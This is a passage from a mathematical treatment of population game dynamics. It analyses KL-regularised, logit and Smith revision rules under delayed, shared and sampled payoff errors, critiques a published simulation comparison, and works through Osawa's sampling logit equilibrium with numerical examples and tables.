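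bᵢ² · xᵢ*(1 − xᵢ*)/(N · aᵢ(aᵢ + λ)),

where aᵢ is the rate at which a small backlog deviation decays by itself and bᵢ measures how strongly an extra share of agents reduces the backlog. For task 3 and forty agents, the standard deviation is about 3 jobs at λ = 1, 11 jobs at λ = 0.1 and 28 jobs at λ = 0.01. If agents ignore payoffs, they should therefore revise quickly, the opposite of what works for the Smith rule.

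Random allocation also raises the average backlog. Because β is below 1, the work a task loses when it has too few agents outweighs what it gains when it has too many. With ten agents, task 1 can complete at most 0.516 jobs per time unit on average, while 0.5 arrive. Even if agents revised so often that the fluctuations averaged out, its backlog would settle at about 115 jobs rather than the equilibrium 94. Task 2 would settle at about 99 and task 3 at about 95. Ten agents who ignored payoffs would therefore do better with a reference distribution that sent slightly more of them to task 1, so x* is not quite the best θ for such a small population. With forty agents, task 1 would settle at about 97 jobs, close enough to equilibrium that the difference hardly matters.

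Paying some attention to payoffs reduces these fluctuations because agents move to a task when its backlog grows. In the same linear approximation, with exact and current payoffs, the response raises the decay rate from aᵢ to about

aᵢ + bᵢxᵢ*(1 − xᵢ*)/η.

At η = 20 jobs and λ = 0.1, this cuts the standard deviation of task 3's backlog from 11 jobs to 4 in a population of forty. A smaller η would reduce it further, but with payoffs delayed by ten time units, the population starts to oscillate when η is below about 11 jobs. The best η is therefore between these two values, as Park and Bezerra's simulations suggest.

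### Do the constants depend on η?

The proposition also provides a check on the theorem. For ten agents and very large η, C(p) equals x*, and the time average of |C(p) − x|² is about 0.056, however large η is. If neither α nor the integral of |g| depended on η, the theorem would imply that this average tends to zero as η grows, so at least one of them must grow with η.

The formula for the storage function shows where the growth comes from. Park and Leonard give the gradient of the KL divergence, which implies that, apart from a constant added to every entry, the gradient of S has entries

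η ln(xᵢ/θᵢ) − pᵢ.

Dividing by η in the theorem leaves ln(xᵢ/θᵢ) − pᵢ/η, where only the payoff term shrinks as η grows. The logarithm multiplies ε + v, so finite-population fluctuations still contribute to the bound. A larger η reduces the effect of payoff errors, because v is at most |p̂ − p|/(2η), but it cannot remove the fluctuations caused by having few agents. That requires more agents or a rule that redraws choices less often.

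The theorem can also become uninformative when a task is empty. If nobody is working on task 1, ln(x₁/θ₁) is minus infinity and generally multiplies a nonzero error, so the right-hand side can be infinite. The mean dynamic avoids this problem because regularised choice keeps every share positive, but a population of ten often has an empty task. A proof that tracked S from one jump to the next could probably avoid the infinity, since S remains finite when a share reaches zero.

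The integral of |g| can also grow without limit as T increases, because random switching never stops and its contribution grows roughly in proportion to T. Dividing both sides by T gives a meaningful bound on the average squared gap over a long period. The starting energy's contribution to this bound vanishes as T grows, but the errors' contribution remains, so the theorem does not imply that a finite population converges.

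The state x can be far from x* even when the gap between x and C(p) is small. If task 3's backlog is ten jobs longer than each of the other two and η is 10 jobs, the rule selects the mix (0.06, 0.14, 0.80). A population in that state has no gap but is far from equilibrium, with too few agents on tasks 1 and 2 to keep up with arrivals. Park and Bezerra describe the gap as a partial indicator of how well agents adapt, and they show that the state is x* when the gap is zero and every backlog is constant. The theorem alone does not bound the largest backlog, which is the quantity they set out to minimise.

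### Was the comparison fair?

In the main comparison, the KL-regularised agents are given the equilibrium shares, x*, as their reference distribution, while the Smith agents don't get this information. In a large population, the shares alone are sufficient, because agents who drew their tasks from x* and never looked at a backlog would eventually bring all three backlogs to 94 jobs.

This advantage matters more when η is large. If the KL-regularised agents had a uniform θ and η were 12 jobs, the largest backlog at the perturbed equilibrium of a large population would be about 100 jobs, compared with 94. That increase is small, so the rule might still have done well without information about x*. At η = 3,000 jobs, task 3's backlog would have to exceed 3,000 jobs before enough agents chose it. Any good performance at the highest η in the simulations is therefore due to θ.

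The revision rates also differ, with λ = 0.1 for the KL-regularised rule and λ = 1 for the Smith rule. Park had already seen the Smith rule oscillate at λ = 1. Park and Bezerra set κ = 1/(2M), where M is an upper bound on the backlogs. Since one backlog starts at 300 jobs, κ is at most 1/600, compared with 1/400 in Park's simulations. With M = 300, the lower κ allows a revision rate 1.5 times as high before oscillations grow, but the extra delay of ten time units lowers that limit again. A rough calculation for a large population gives a limit of about λ = 0.03, far below the λ = 1 used.

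Giving both rules the same λ would not make the test fair either. A Smith agent's switching rate depends only on the product λκ and the perceived payoff differences. With λ = 1 and κ = 1/600, an agent that believes another task has 60 more jobs switches to it about once every ten time units. A KL-regularised agent at λ = 0.1 also revises once every ten time units on average, but when payoffs are equal it still changes task at 56 per cent of its revisions, while the Smith agent would not switch.

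At the published settings, the KL-regularised population is no less sensitive to payoff errors than the Smith population. If all agents at equilibrium overestimate task 3's backlog by ten jobs, about 0.7 per cent of the Smith population initially moves to task 3 per time unit. If they underestimate it by ten jobs, about 2 per cent leaves. In the KL-regularised population with η = 12 jobs, about 2 per cent moves in either case. Its better performance must therefore have another cause, most likely the constant pull towards θ. At λ = 0.1, this pull removes a tenth of any deviation per time unit, whatever the payoffs. The Smith rule has no such term, so a deviation persists until it changes the backlogs and the agents learn of the change.

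A fair test would tune λκ for the Smith rule as carefully as λ and η for the KL-regularised rule, using the same measure of performance. It would also give agents under both rules the same information about the equilibrium, either by running the KL-regularised rule with a uniform θ or by letting Smith agents draw a task from x* at some of their revisions. The second option would show whether the benefit comes from knowing x* or from the KL-regularised rule itself. Both populations should use the same networks and observers over many random runs, because with ten agents the results depend heavily on the single observer's position in the network. If switching takes time or energy, as it does for robots that have to travel, the comparison should also count switches.

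Without such a test, the simulations support only the conclusion that the KL-regularised rule can help a population stay steady when its payoff information is late and unreliable, if it already knows a good allocation. They do not support the broader claim that the rule is better suited to realistic conditions.

### Finding the reference distribution

Park and Bezerra leave learning x*, and with it θ, to future work. In their example, calculating x* requires the arrival rate and working speed of every task. A designer who knew these could assign agents in the right proportions from the start and would need payoffs only to correct for random deviations and changes in the workload.

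Park and Leonard's method of repeatedly resetting θ to the current population state cannot be used unchanged with ten agents. If task 1 were empty at a reset, its reference probability θ₁ would become zero, and no agent would ever choose the task again, however large its backlog grew. When agents draw from x*, the chance that task 1 is empty at a given moment is about 25 per cent with ten agents, 6 per cent with twenty and 0.4 per cent with forty.

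Resetting θ to an average of past states would reduce this risk. When agents draw from a fixed mix, averaging over a long period T reduces the variance of the state by a factor of about λT/2. At λ = 0.1, an average over 1,000 time units has a fiftieth of the variance of a single observation, and the chance that task 1 stays empty throughout is negligible. However, reaching equilibrium would take longer, because agents would have to keep the same θ for the whole period and one reset closes only part of the gap. If the arrival rates changed during that period, the average would reflect an outdated allocation.

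## Bias and variance near equilibrium: a choice between two routes

The ten-agent simulations combine delay, poor communication, a small population and prior knowledge of x*, so it is hard to tell which factor produces which result. With only two routes, we can calculate the effect of each kind of payoff error separately. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

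### The linear approximation

Let x be the share of drivers on route 1, and let that route's payoff advantage over route 2 be −a(x − x*). The advantage is zero at the Nash equilibrium x* and falls by a as the share goes from 0 to 1. This example uses x* = 0.7 and a = 1. In the earlier commuting example, a was 40 minutes, so a payoff error of 0.1 here corresponds to four minutes there.

Suppose agents perceive the advantage with an error e, and their reference distribution puts a share θ = x* + δ on route 1. If the perceived advantage is zero, a revising agent picks route 1 with probability θ. Each small increase in the perceived advantage raises this probability by about v/η times as much, where v = x*(1 − x*). With u = x − x* and κ = va/η, the mean dynamic near equilibrium is

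du/dt = λ[δ + κe/a − (1 + κ)u].

Here κ measures how strongly agents respond to congestion. If route 1 has one percentage point too many drivers, the probability of choosing it falls by κ percentage points. (In these formulas c, rather than κ, stands for the constant in the Smith rule.)

For a constant error, the population comes to rest at

u = δ/(1 + κ) + (κ/(1 + κ)) · (e/a).

This is a weighted average of the reference θ and the apparent Nash equilibrium x* + e/a, where the two payoffs look equal. At η = 0.35, κ is 0.6, so the reference has a weight of 62.5 per cent and the apparent equilibrium has the remaining 37.5 per cent. The same formula applies to the commuters with the faulty traffic report. Their κ was 1.5 at η = 5, their reference was the true 75 per cent and their apparent equilibrium was 70 per cent, which gives the 72 per cent found before.

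A reference that is wrong by δ therefore displaces the rest point by δ/(1 + κ). For a uniform reference, δ is −0.2, and the formula predicts a share of 0.575 at η = 0.35. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, solved the rest-point equation exactly for the logit rule with two strategies. Let W_r(z) be the number y that satisfies

y exp(y) + ry = z.

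The rest point is then W_r(kr)/k, with k = a/η and r = exp(ax*/η). At η = 0.35 this gives 0.583, so the linear formula is off by less than one percentage point. Gavin and colleagues also prove that games like this one, in which each strategy does better when it is rare, have only one rest point at every η.

### Fluctuations from having few agents

Suppose the reference is correct, payoffs are exact and the population has N agents. At equilibrium, a revising agent comes from route 2 and picks route 1 with probability v, and makes the opposite move with the same probability. Each such move changes x by 1/N, and there are Nλ revisions per unit of time, so random switching adds 2λv/N per unit of time to the mean of u². The pull back to equilibrium removes 2λ(1 + κ) times that mean. The two balance when the variance is

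v/(N(1 + κ)).

For very large η, κ is zero and the result is v/N, the variance of independent random choices. This agrees with Park and Bezerra's proposition. The revision rate cancels out.

### Fluctuations from a shared error

Now suppose that all agents see the same error e, which varies around zero with variance s² and correlation time T. The correlation between its values at two moments is multiplied by exp(−1) for every T time units between them. Let r now be the rate λ(1 + κ) at which the population returns to equilibrium.

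The error pushes u at the rate λκe/a. In the long run, the average of the product ue must be constant, which requires

(r + 1/T) · mean(ue) = (λκ/a)s².

The average of u² must also be constant, so r · mean(u²) = (λκ/a) · mean(ue). Combining the two equations gives the variance due to the shared error:

(s²/a²) · (κ/(1 + κ))² · r/(r + 1/T).

The factor s²/a² is the variance of the apparent Nash equilibrium. The next factor is the square of the weight on payoffs, and the last reflects how well the population can track the apparent equilibrium as it moves. Because the agents share the same error, the product does not depend on how many there are.

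### The best η

The two variances add because the error is independent of the agents' random choices. The table uses N = 40, s = 0.1, λ = 0.1, T = 10 and a correct reference. Variances are in thousandths.

| η | κ | Few agents | Shared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 1.01 | 5.47 | 6.48 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.69 | 3.47 | 5.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 2.56 | 1.76 | 4.32 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 3.28 | 0.87 | 4.15 |
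| 1 | 0.21 | 4.34 | 0.16 | 4.50 |
| Very large | 0 | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 |

The typical distance from equilibrium is smallest at η ≈ 0.34. At a lower η, agents follow the shared error too closely, and at a higher one they do too little to correct the random imbalances between the routes. The benefit of choosing η well is modest. The typical distance is 6.4 percentage points at the best η and 7.2 if agents ignore payoffs and draw their route from the correct reference.

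An intermediate optimum does not always exist. Some response to payoffs always reduces the variance when the reference is correct, because the few-agents term falls in proportion to κ for small κ and the shared-error term grows only with its square. But lowering η further becomes harmful at some point only if

(s²/a²)(2 + 1/(λT)) > v/N.

With 40 agents, this requires s to be above about 0.04. For smaller errors, the formulas favour the lowest possible η.

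In this example, smaller populations should use less regularisation. The best η is about 4 for 400 agents and about 0.03 for ten, although the linear approximation is unreliable at such a low η. A small population needs payoff information to correct its own fluctuations. A large population hardly fluctuates by itself, so if its reference is correct, responding to payoffs mostly adds error.

### The cost of a wrong reference

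All these results assume that θ = x*. When the reference is wrong, the mean squared distance from the Nash equilibrium is the variance plus the square of the displacement.

With a uniform reference and η = 0.35, the displacement is 0.117. Its square, 0.0137, is about three times the variance, and the typical distance from equilibrium is 13.5 percentage points. Lowering η reduces the displacement but makes the population follow the shared error more closely. The best compromise is at η ≈ 0.05, where the share averages 0.67 and the typical distance is about 9 percentage points. Agents who had the correct reference and ignored payoffs would be closer to equilibrium.

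A less extreme error in the reference does much less harm. If the reference is off by five percentage points, the best η is about 0.21 and the typical distance is 7.0 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for a perfect reference. The best η therefore depends on how accurate the reference is as well as on the payoff errors. A designer who tunes η with θ = x* and then uses that η with a guessed θ will have set it too high.

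### What the revision rate changes

The revision rate λ affects only the last factor of the shared-error variance, not the displacement δ/(1 + κ) or the few-agents variance. A population that revises slowly averages the error over a longer period, so agents can respond more strongly to payoffs. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 reduces the best η from about 0.55 to about 0.11, and the variance at the best η from 0.0045 to 0.0028.

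The drawback of slow revision is that deviations last longer. With the best η at λ = 0.01, a deviation takes about 34 time units to shrink by a factor of e, compared with about 6 at λ = 0.1. This delay matters less for the two routes, where travel times depend only on current traffic, than for the robots, whose backlogs grow.

If the shared error is permanent, T is infinite and the last factor is 1 for every λ, so only a larger η helps.

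### Where the linear approximation weakens

The formulas treat the choice probability as linear in the perceived payoff difference, which is accurate when that difference is small compared with η. A typical difference is 0.28η at η = 0.35, 0.7η at η = 0.1 and slightly more than η at η = 0.05, so the first row of the table is only a rough guide.

The curve also bends, so with 70 per cent of drivers on route 1, an apparent loss on that route lowers the probability of choosing it by more than an equal apparent gain raises it. Fluctuations therefore reduce route 1's average share by about 0.2 percentage points at η = 0.35 and 0.7 at η = 0.1.

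At very low η, two other limits become important. One driver's switch changes the payoff difference by 0.025, which is enough to reverse the next driver's choice if η is much smaller than that. Also, at λ = 0.1, route 1's share can rise by at most 0.03 per time unit, even if every revising agent chooses route 1, and can fall by at most 0.07.

### Published Gaussian approximations

The few-agents formula is a special case of a general theorem. In *Evolution and Equilibrium under Inexact Information*, Sandholm (2002) scales deviations from a rest point by √N and proves that, as N grows, the scaled deviations follow a linear diffusion, which is a pull towards zero plus Gaussian noise of constant strength. The mean dynamic is a law of large numbers for the population, and this theorem is the corresponding central limit theorem. For the two routes, with time measured in units of 1/λ, the pull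 is −(1 + κ) times the scaled deviation, and the noise has variance 2v per unit of time. The long-run variance is therefore v/(1 + κ) for the scaled deviation and v/(N(1 + κ)) for the share itself.

The theorem also shows that if the population starts exactly at the rest point, the variance after time t is 1 − exp(−2rt) times its long-run value. At η = 0.35, it reaches 95 per cent of that value after about nine time units. Sandholm proves that fluctuations around an equilibrium that uses all strategies settle into a fixed distribution if every eigenvalue of the linearised mean dynamic has a negative real part and random moves are possible in every direction. At an unstable equilibrium, such as the mixed one in a coordination game, the variance grows without limit on the magnified scale.

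Davis and Nihan (1993) had already obtained a similar result for traffic. *Large Population Approximations of a General Stochastic Traffic Assignment Model* shows that, with many travellers, route choice is approximately the sum of a nonlinear deterministic process and a linear Gaussian one. They point out that analysts can use this approximation to estimate a model's parameters from a series of traffic counts, and that the computation is feasible for logit choice. On the two routes without payoff errors, for example, analysts could estimate κ from the size of the fluctuations and then λ from the speed at which they fade.

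These approximations are limited because the variance formula grows without bound as 1 + κ approaches zero, which can happen in coordination games, where a is negative. In the game with two technical standards, the formula gives about ten times the variance of independent random choices at η = 0.32, just before the lower equilibrium vanishes. In *A simple mean field model for social interactions*, Collet, Dai Pra and Sartori (2009) derive normal fluctuations around the large-population limit but analyse critical parameter values separately. They find that random differences between individuals make critical fluctuations appear on a shorter time scale.

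*Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (2025), which models a population of varying size, finds that the linear approximation also fails when the environment can support only a small population. Kaniovski warns more generally, in *On Misapplications of Diffusion Approximations in Birth and Death Processes*, that researchers often misapply such approximations when studying the long-run behaviour of noisy evolution.

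With two strategies and no shared error, there is an independent check. The method used for the coordination game shows that, for large N, the time the population spends near x is roughly proportional to

exp(−N[D(x‖x*) + a(x − x*)²/(2η)]).

Near x*, the divergence D(x‖x*) is about (x − x*)²/(2v), so the whole expression is a normal distribution with variance v/(N(1 + κ)), as before.

The published theorem does not cover the shared-error term, because Sandholm assumes that agents draw their payoff errors independently given the population state. He leaves payoff noise that affects everyone to future research. He also requires switching probabilities to be differentiable in the population state. This excludes the Smith rule with exact payoffs, whose switching probabilities have a kink where payoffs are equal.

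### The Smith rule under the same errors

With exact payoffs, the variance under the Smith rule is zero once 28 of the 40 drivers are on route 1. A constant shared error moves Smith agents all the way to the apparent Nash equilibrium, as happened with the faulty traffic report. KL-regularised agents with a correct reference and η = 0.35 move only 37.5 per cent as far.

If the shared error fluctuates, Smith agents follow it only gradually, because small perceived differences cause little switching. For λ = 0.1, c = 1 and the same error as in the table, an approximate calculation gives a variance of about 0.0033 for route 1's share. The error also lowers the average share to about 0.675. Route 1 has more drivers than route 2, so an apparent loss on route 1 triggers more switching than an apparent gain of the same size.

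*Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018) provides a precedent for shared fluctuations that shift an average. It shows that periodic or random changes in payoffs can move the stable state of the replicator equation, and can even make a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one strategy is always better, evolve like a Hawk-Dove game, in which both strategies survive. In that paper, the payoffs themselves fluctuate, rather than the agents' estimates of them.

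Independent errors also bias the Smith rule, as in the commuting example. Suppose each revising agent draws its own normally distributed error with standard deviation s. When the payoffs are equal, agents on either route perceive an average gain of about 0.4s from switching, counting apparent losses as zero. The flows are in proportion to the number of drivers on each route, which creates a pull towards equal shares. A small true payoff advantage changes the net flow by about half as much as it would if everyone used the same route. Together,

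dx/dt ≈ λc[0.8s(½ − x) − ½a(x − x*)].

The random mutations in Sandholm's imitation example create the same kind of pull, adding 2ε(½ − x) to the mean dynamic. The two terms match if ε = 0.4λcs.

The rest point is

x = (x* + g/2)/(1 + g), where g = 1.6s/a.

This is again a weighted average, of the Nash equilibrium and an even split. Independent errors therefore make the Smith rule behave like a regularised rule with a uniform reference. For s = 0.1, the share is 0.67, and it approaches 0.5 as the errors grow. Neither λ nor c appears in the formula, so slower revision does not change this bias.

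At x = 0.7 and with equal payoffs, the errors change the net flow per revision by about 0.016c, which is still much less than the 0.08c or more that Park's general bound on this error term would allow. The bound is larger because it ignores that most switches in one direction cancel switches in the other.

The KL-regularised rule responds smoothly to payoffs, which makes it less sensitive to small independent errors. Its bias with a correct reference is approximately

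v(2x* − 1)s²/(2η²(1 + κ)).

Halving the errors reduces this bias to a quarter but only halves the bias of the Smith rule. The average share is 0.698 at η = 0.35 and about 0.69 at η = 0.1. It falls to 0.66 as η goes to zero, because agents then choose whichever route looks better and the reference has no effect.

With a uniform reference, independent errors barely change the share of 0.58 at η = 0.35. Reducing η brings the share closer to 0.7, but never above 0.66. The logit rule is therefore more biased than the Smith rule here at every η.

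### Comparing the rules

The next table shows the typical distance from the Nash equilibrium, in percentage points, with bias and variance combined. It again uses 40 agents, s = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and T = 10, with c = 1 for the Smith rule. The values are approximate, especially at η = 0.05.

| Rule | Shared error | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised, θ = x*, η = 0.35 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Logit, η = 0.35 | 13.5 | 13 |
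| Logit, η = 0.05 | 9 | 6 |
| Smith | 6.3 | 4 |

The Smith rule does about as well as the KL-regularised rule under the shared error, without needing x*. Under independent errors it does better, because it keeps agents from switching when payoffs are nearly equal. The KL-regularised rule could nearly match this with η ≈ 0.06, but only with a perfect reference.

The Smith rule does well under the shared error partly because it responds slowly. It returns to equilibrium at a rate of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the KL-regularised rule at η = 0.35. If the KL-regularised agents used η ≈ 0.07 and revised less often, so that they returned as slowly as the Smith agents, their typical distance from equilibrium would be just under 6 percentage points.

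These results do not contradict Park and Bezerra's simulations, in which agents also act on late payoffs.

The ranking changes when errors are larger. If the standard deviation of the shared error is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the typical distance under the Smith rule is roughly 15 percentage points at the same settings. Under the KL-regularised rule with a perfect reference and η ≈ 3.6, it is about 7 points. Under the logit rule it is about 16 points even at the best η, so the KL-regularised rule's improvement comes from knowing x*, not from regularisation alone.

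## Logit choice from a small sample of opponents

The two-route calculation treated the size of the payoff error as given. When agents judge payoffs from a few observations, the size of the error depends on the sample size and the population state. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines this kind of error with logit choice.

### The model and its two limits

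A revising agent observes the current strategies of k randomly chosen members of the population. Let w be the list of each strategy's share of the sample. The agent computes the payoffs F(w), as if the sample were the whole population, and applies the logit rule to them. The agent knows how payoffs depend on the population state but can only estimate the state from the sample.

Write Pᵢ(w) for the logit probability of strategy i at payoffs F(w). Averaging over all the samples an agent might draw at state x gives

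Lᵢ(x) = E[Pᵢ(w)],

and the mean dynamic is dx/dt = λ(L(x) − x). A sampling logit equilibrium is a state with x = L(x). At least one always exists, and every strategy is in use there. Agents draw separate samples, so in a very large population their errors move the rest point without causing fluctuations.

The rule approaches ordinary logit choice as k grows with η fixed, because the samples become accurate. As η falls to zero with k fixed, it approaches a rule in which each agent picks the best strategy against its sample. Osborne and Rubinstein had already studied the equilibria of this second rule.

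The commuter in the earlier example asks four colleagues how they drove in. If 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them took the highway, its apparent advantage is 30, 20, 10, 0 or −10 minutes. At η = 5, the commuter picks the highway with probability 0.998, 0.982, 0.881, 0.5 or 0.119 respectively. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by the chance of each sample, and setting the result equal to x gives an equilibrium highway share of 63.2 per cent, compared with the Nash share of 75 per cent. The same calculation gives the following equilibrium highway shares, in per cent, for other sample sizes and values of η.

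| η (minutes) | Exact payoffs | Sample of 20 | Sample of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 58.0 |

Sampling matters less as η rises. Asking only four colleagues adds 8.5 percentage points to the displacement from the Nash equilibrium at η = 1, about 3 points at η = 5 and 0.3 points at η = 20. But the displacement caused by the logit rule itself grows from 2.4 to 16.7 points over the same range, so the total is largest at the highest η in every column. Lowering η from 5 to 1 brings the population 6 points closer to the equilibrium when payoffs are exact, but only one point closer when people ask four colleagues.

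### The variance premium

For large samples, a second-order expansion shows where the displacement comes from. Let eᵢ = Fᵢ(w) − Fᵢ(x) be the error in strategy i's estimated payoff. Only relative payoffs matter, so let dᵢ be this error minus the average error across strategies, weighted by the logit probabilities Pᵢ at the true state. Expanding the logit formula gives

Pᵢ(w) ≈ Pᵢ [1 + dᵢ/η + (dᵢ² − Σⱼ Pⱼdⱼ²)/(2η²)].

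Now average over samples. If payoffs are linear in the population state, the errors have mean zero and the middle term disappears. The last term remains, because squares do not cancel. A strategy gains probability if its relative payoff estimate varies more than the weighted average. Osawa calls the quantity

vᵢ = Var(dᵢ)/(2η²)

the variance premium. The variance of a sample share is proportional to 1/k, so the premium is of order 1/(kη²). It arises because logit weights are exponential. Overestimating a payoff raises the strategy's weight by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

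With two strategies, the correction to the probability P of choosing the first is

P(1 − P)(1 − 2P) · V/(2η²),

where V is the variance of the estimated payoff difference. The sign depends only on whether P is above or below one half. Sampling therefore always favours the strategy that looks worse at the true payoffs, which logit choice already uses too often. (The worse strategy has the more variable relative payoff because the weighted average mostly follows the better one.)

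If each commuter asks 20 colleagues, the estimated difference in travel time between the roads has a standard deviation of about 4.2 minutes. At the logit equilibrium for η = 5, the correction lowers the probability of choosing the highway by 2.6 percentage points, as if the back road had become about 0.6 minutes faster. Congestion then offsets most of this drop, because the highway speeds up as drivers leave. The highway's share should settle about 0.9 points lower, at 65.5 per cent; the exact figure is 65.6 per cent.

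With four colleagues, the same formula gives 61.8 per cent instead of the exact 63.2. At η = 1 and with a sample of four, it would change the probability of choosing the highway by −3.6, which is impossible. Osawa proves that the error of the approximation is at most of order 1/(k²η⁴) for η up to 1, so it is small relative to the correction only when kη² is large. If payoffs are of order one and η = 0.1, this requires samples in the hundreds.

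When the approximation is good, every sampling logit equilibrium lies near a logit equilibrium of a game with slightly different payoffs, much as virtual payoffs turn a logit equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium. The converse needs an extra condition, because near a value of η at which two equilibria merge and vanish, even a tiny approximation error could determine whether they exist.

### The curvature premium

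With nonlinear payoffs, the estimates are wrong on average as well, and Osawa's curvature premium is this average error divided by η,

qᵢ = E[eᵢ]/η,

which is of order 1/(kη). It is positive for a payoff function that curves upwards and negative for one that curves downwards.

One of his examples is a congestion game in which road 1 costs x₁ and road 2 costs 2x₂², so the Nash equilibrium is an even split. The average of a squared sample share exceeds the square of the true share by x₂(1 − x₂)/k. At the even split, agents overestimate the cost of road 2 by 0.5/k on average, which raises it from 0.5 to 0.55 with samples of ten. Their estimate for road 1 is right on average. The variance premium is zero at this state because agents choose both roads equally often, so the curvature premium alone determines the direction of the shift. With η = 1 and samples of ten, it puts about 0.7 percentage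 points too many drivers on road 1.

In units of payoff, the variance premium is of order 1/(kη) and the curvature premium is of order 1/k, so a larger η shrinks only the variance premium. The average misjudgement of road 2 is the same at every η, but agents respond to it less when η is large.

The curvature premium arises because agents put the sample shares straight into the payoff function, and Osawa notes that other estimators might change or eliminate it. In this example, an agent could remove it by replacing the squared sample share w₂² with w₂(kw₂ − 1)/(k − 1), which is correct on average for any k of at least 2. The variance premium would remain, since it requires only that estimates vary.

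### When both kinds of noise shrink together

Sampling errors shrink like 1/√k, so they become negligible beside the noise in logit choice if η stays fixed as k grows, but dominate it if η falls faster than 1/√k. In the borderline case, √k·η stays close to a constant τ, so agents become more responsive at the same rate as their information improves.

When a commuter samples k colleagues near the Nash equilibrium, the sampling error in the payoff difference has a standard deviation of about 17.3/√k minutes. The Gumbel shocks behind the logit rule add noise to the difference with a standard deviation of about 1.8η. The two standard deviations are equal at η ≈ 4.8 when k = 4 and at η ≈ 1 when k = 100.

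Osawa analyses this limit for games with linear payoffs and a Nash equilibrium x* that uses every strategy. He also requires that any small move away from x* change at least one payoff difference. Near x*, write the state as x* + h/√k. The sample then lies at x* + (h + Z)/√k, where Z is approximately Gaussian with the covariance of a single random draw at x*. In the limit, an agent chooses the strategy with the highest value of

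[A(h + Z)]ᵢ + τεᵢ,

where A is the payoff matrix and the εᵢ are independent Gumbel shocks. The Gaussian errors are correlated across strategies, because one sample determines all the estimated payoffs. Exactly one displacement h makes the resulting choice probabilities equal x*. For large enough k there is a single sampling logit equilibrium close to x* + h/√k, and it approaches x* at the rate 1/√k. Quadrupling the sample, and halving η along with it, roughly halves the distance from the Nash equilibrium.

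On the two roads, with x the highway share, h must satisfy

E[1/(1 + exp(40(h + Z)/τ))] = 0.75, where Z has variance 0.1875.

As τ goes to zero, only the sampling error remains and h approaches −0.29. Commuters who ask 100 colleagues and pick the faster-looking road would end up about 3 percentage points below the Nash share. When τ is large, h is approximately −(0.0275τ + 1.875/τ), where the first term is logit's own displacement and the second comes from the variance premium. The magnitude of h grows with τ throughout, so in this example regularisation never brings a population with sampled information closer to the Nash equilibrium.

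The limiting equilibrium is locally stable for large k if the game is strictly contractive. It is unstable when it lies near the mixed equilibrium of a two-strategy coordination game. These local results do not rule out equilibria elsewhere. The errors have a fixed distribution only in the limit. With a finite sample, their spread changes with the population state, so Hofbauer and Sandholm's global convergence theorem does not carry over, because it assumes that payoff shocks have the same distribution at every state.

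### Exact results for very small samples

The coordination game with exact payoffs had three equilibria when η was low, and a population of 50 agents could take centuries to leave the inferior one. That equilibrium can disappear when agents sample only a few opponents.

With k = 1, the sampling logit equilibrium is unique in any population game, and the population converges to it from any starting state. An agent who sees one opponent using strategy j chooses strategy i with a fixed probability Πᵢⱼ, so L(x) = Πx is linear. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of a Markov chain that can move between any two strategies, and such a chain has only one. For the two technical standards at η = 0.2, an agent who meets a user of strategy 2 picks strategy 1 with probability 0.0067, while one who meets a user of strategy 1 picks strategy 2 with probability 0.00005. The second mistake is much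 rarer, so 99.3 per cent of the population ends up using strategy 1. But the change is slow because agents mostly copy whomever they meet. If everyone starts on strategy 2, half the population has switched after about 100 revisions per agent.

With k = 2, the equilibrium is again unique and globally attracting in every two-strategy game. The net flow into strategy 1 is a quadratic function of its share, positive when nobody uses the strategy and negative when everybody does, so it crosses zero exactly once. This argument fails with three strategies, and Osawa gives a coordination game with matching payoffs of 1, 6 and 6 that can have three equilibria at k = 2.

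For larger samples he has an exact condition for coordination games with two strategies. Suppose agents get s for matching on strategy 1 and t for matching on strategy 2, with s > t > 0. Strategy 1 is then risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice against an even split. The sampling logit equilibrium is unique and globally attracting at every η if and only if

s ≥ (k − 1)t.

Under this condition, the population moves entirely to strategy 1 as η goes to zero. The condition requires that seeing a single user of strategy 1 among k opponents is enough to make strategy 1 at least as attractive as strategy 2. The curve of L against x is then concave, so it cannot cross the diagonal three times.

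The two technical standards have s = 2 and t = 1, so the condition holds for samples of up to three. At k = 3 and η = 0.2, half of a large population that starts on strategy 2 has switched after only about eight revisions per agent. With samples of four, the equilibrium near strategy 2 returns for small η, because one user of strategy 1 in the sample is too few to make strategy 1 do as well as strategy 2. As η goes to zero, a population with fewer than about 23 per cent on strategy 1 stays near strategy 2, compared with 33 per cent when payoffs are exact.

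Osawa points out that Kreindler and Young studied the same mean dynamic for two strategies in 2013. They proved that, for samples of three or more, if s > (k − 1)t, the expected number of revisions per agent before half the population uses strategy 1 stays bounded as the population grows. With exact payoffs and a small η, by contrast, the wait grows exponentially with population size.

### How much of this needs the logit rule?

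The selection of an equilibrium comes mostly from sampling. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, obtained it for agents who choose the best response to their sample, without any logit noise. They call a strategy 1/k-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least a share 1/k of the population uses it. An agent who samples k opponents then rejects the strategy only if none of them uses it. If x is the strategy's share,

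dx/dt = λ[1 − (1 − x)ᵏ − x],

which is positive for every x strictly between 0 and 1 when k is at least 2. The population therefore converges to the strategy from any state in which somebody uses it.

Without logit noise, a state in which nobody uses strategy 1 is still a rest point, since no sample can include a user of it. Under the logit rule, that state is no longer a rest point. The rule also settles the borderline case s = (k − 1)t, in which the two strategies look equally good when the sample includes one user of strategy 1.

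Not everyone has to be poorly informed. Oyama and colleagues let the sample size vary at random and prove that a 1/k-dominant strategy still takes over if

Σ (from m = 1 to k) πₘ [1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵐ] > 1/k,

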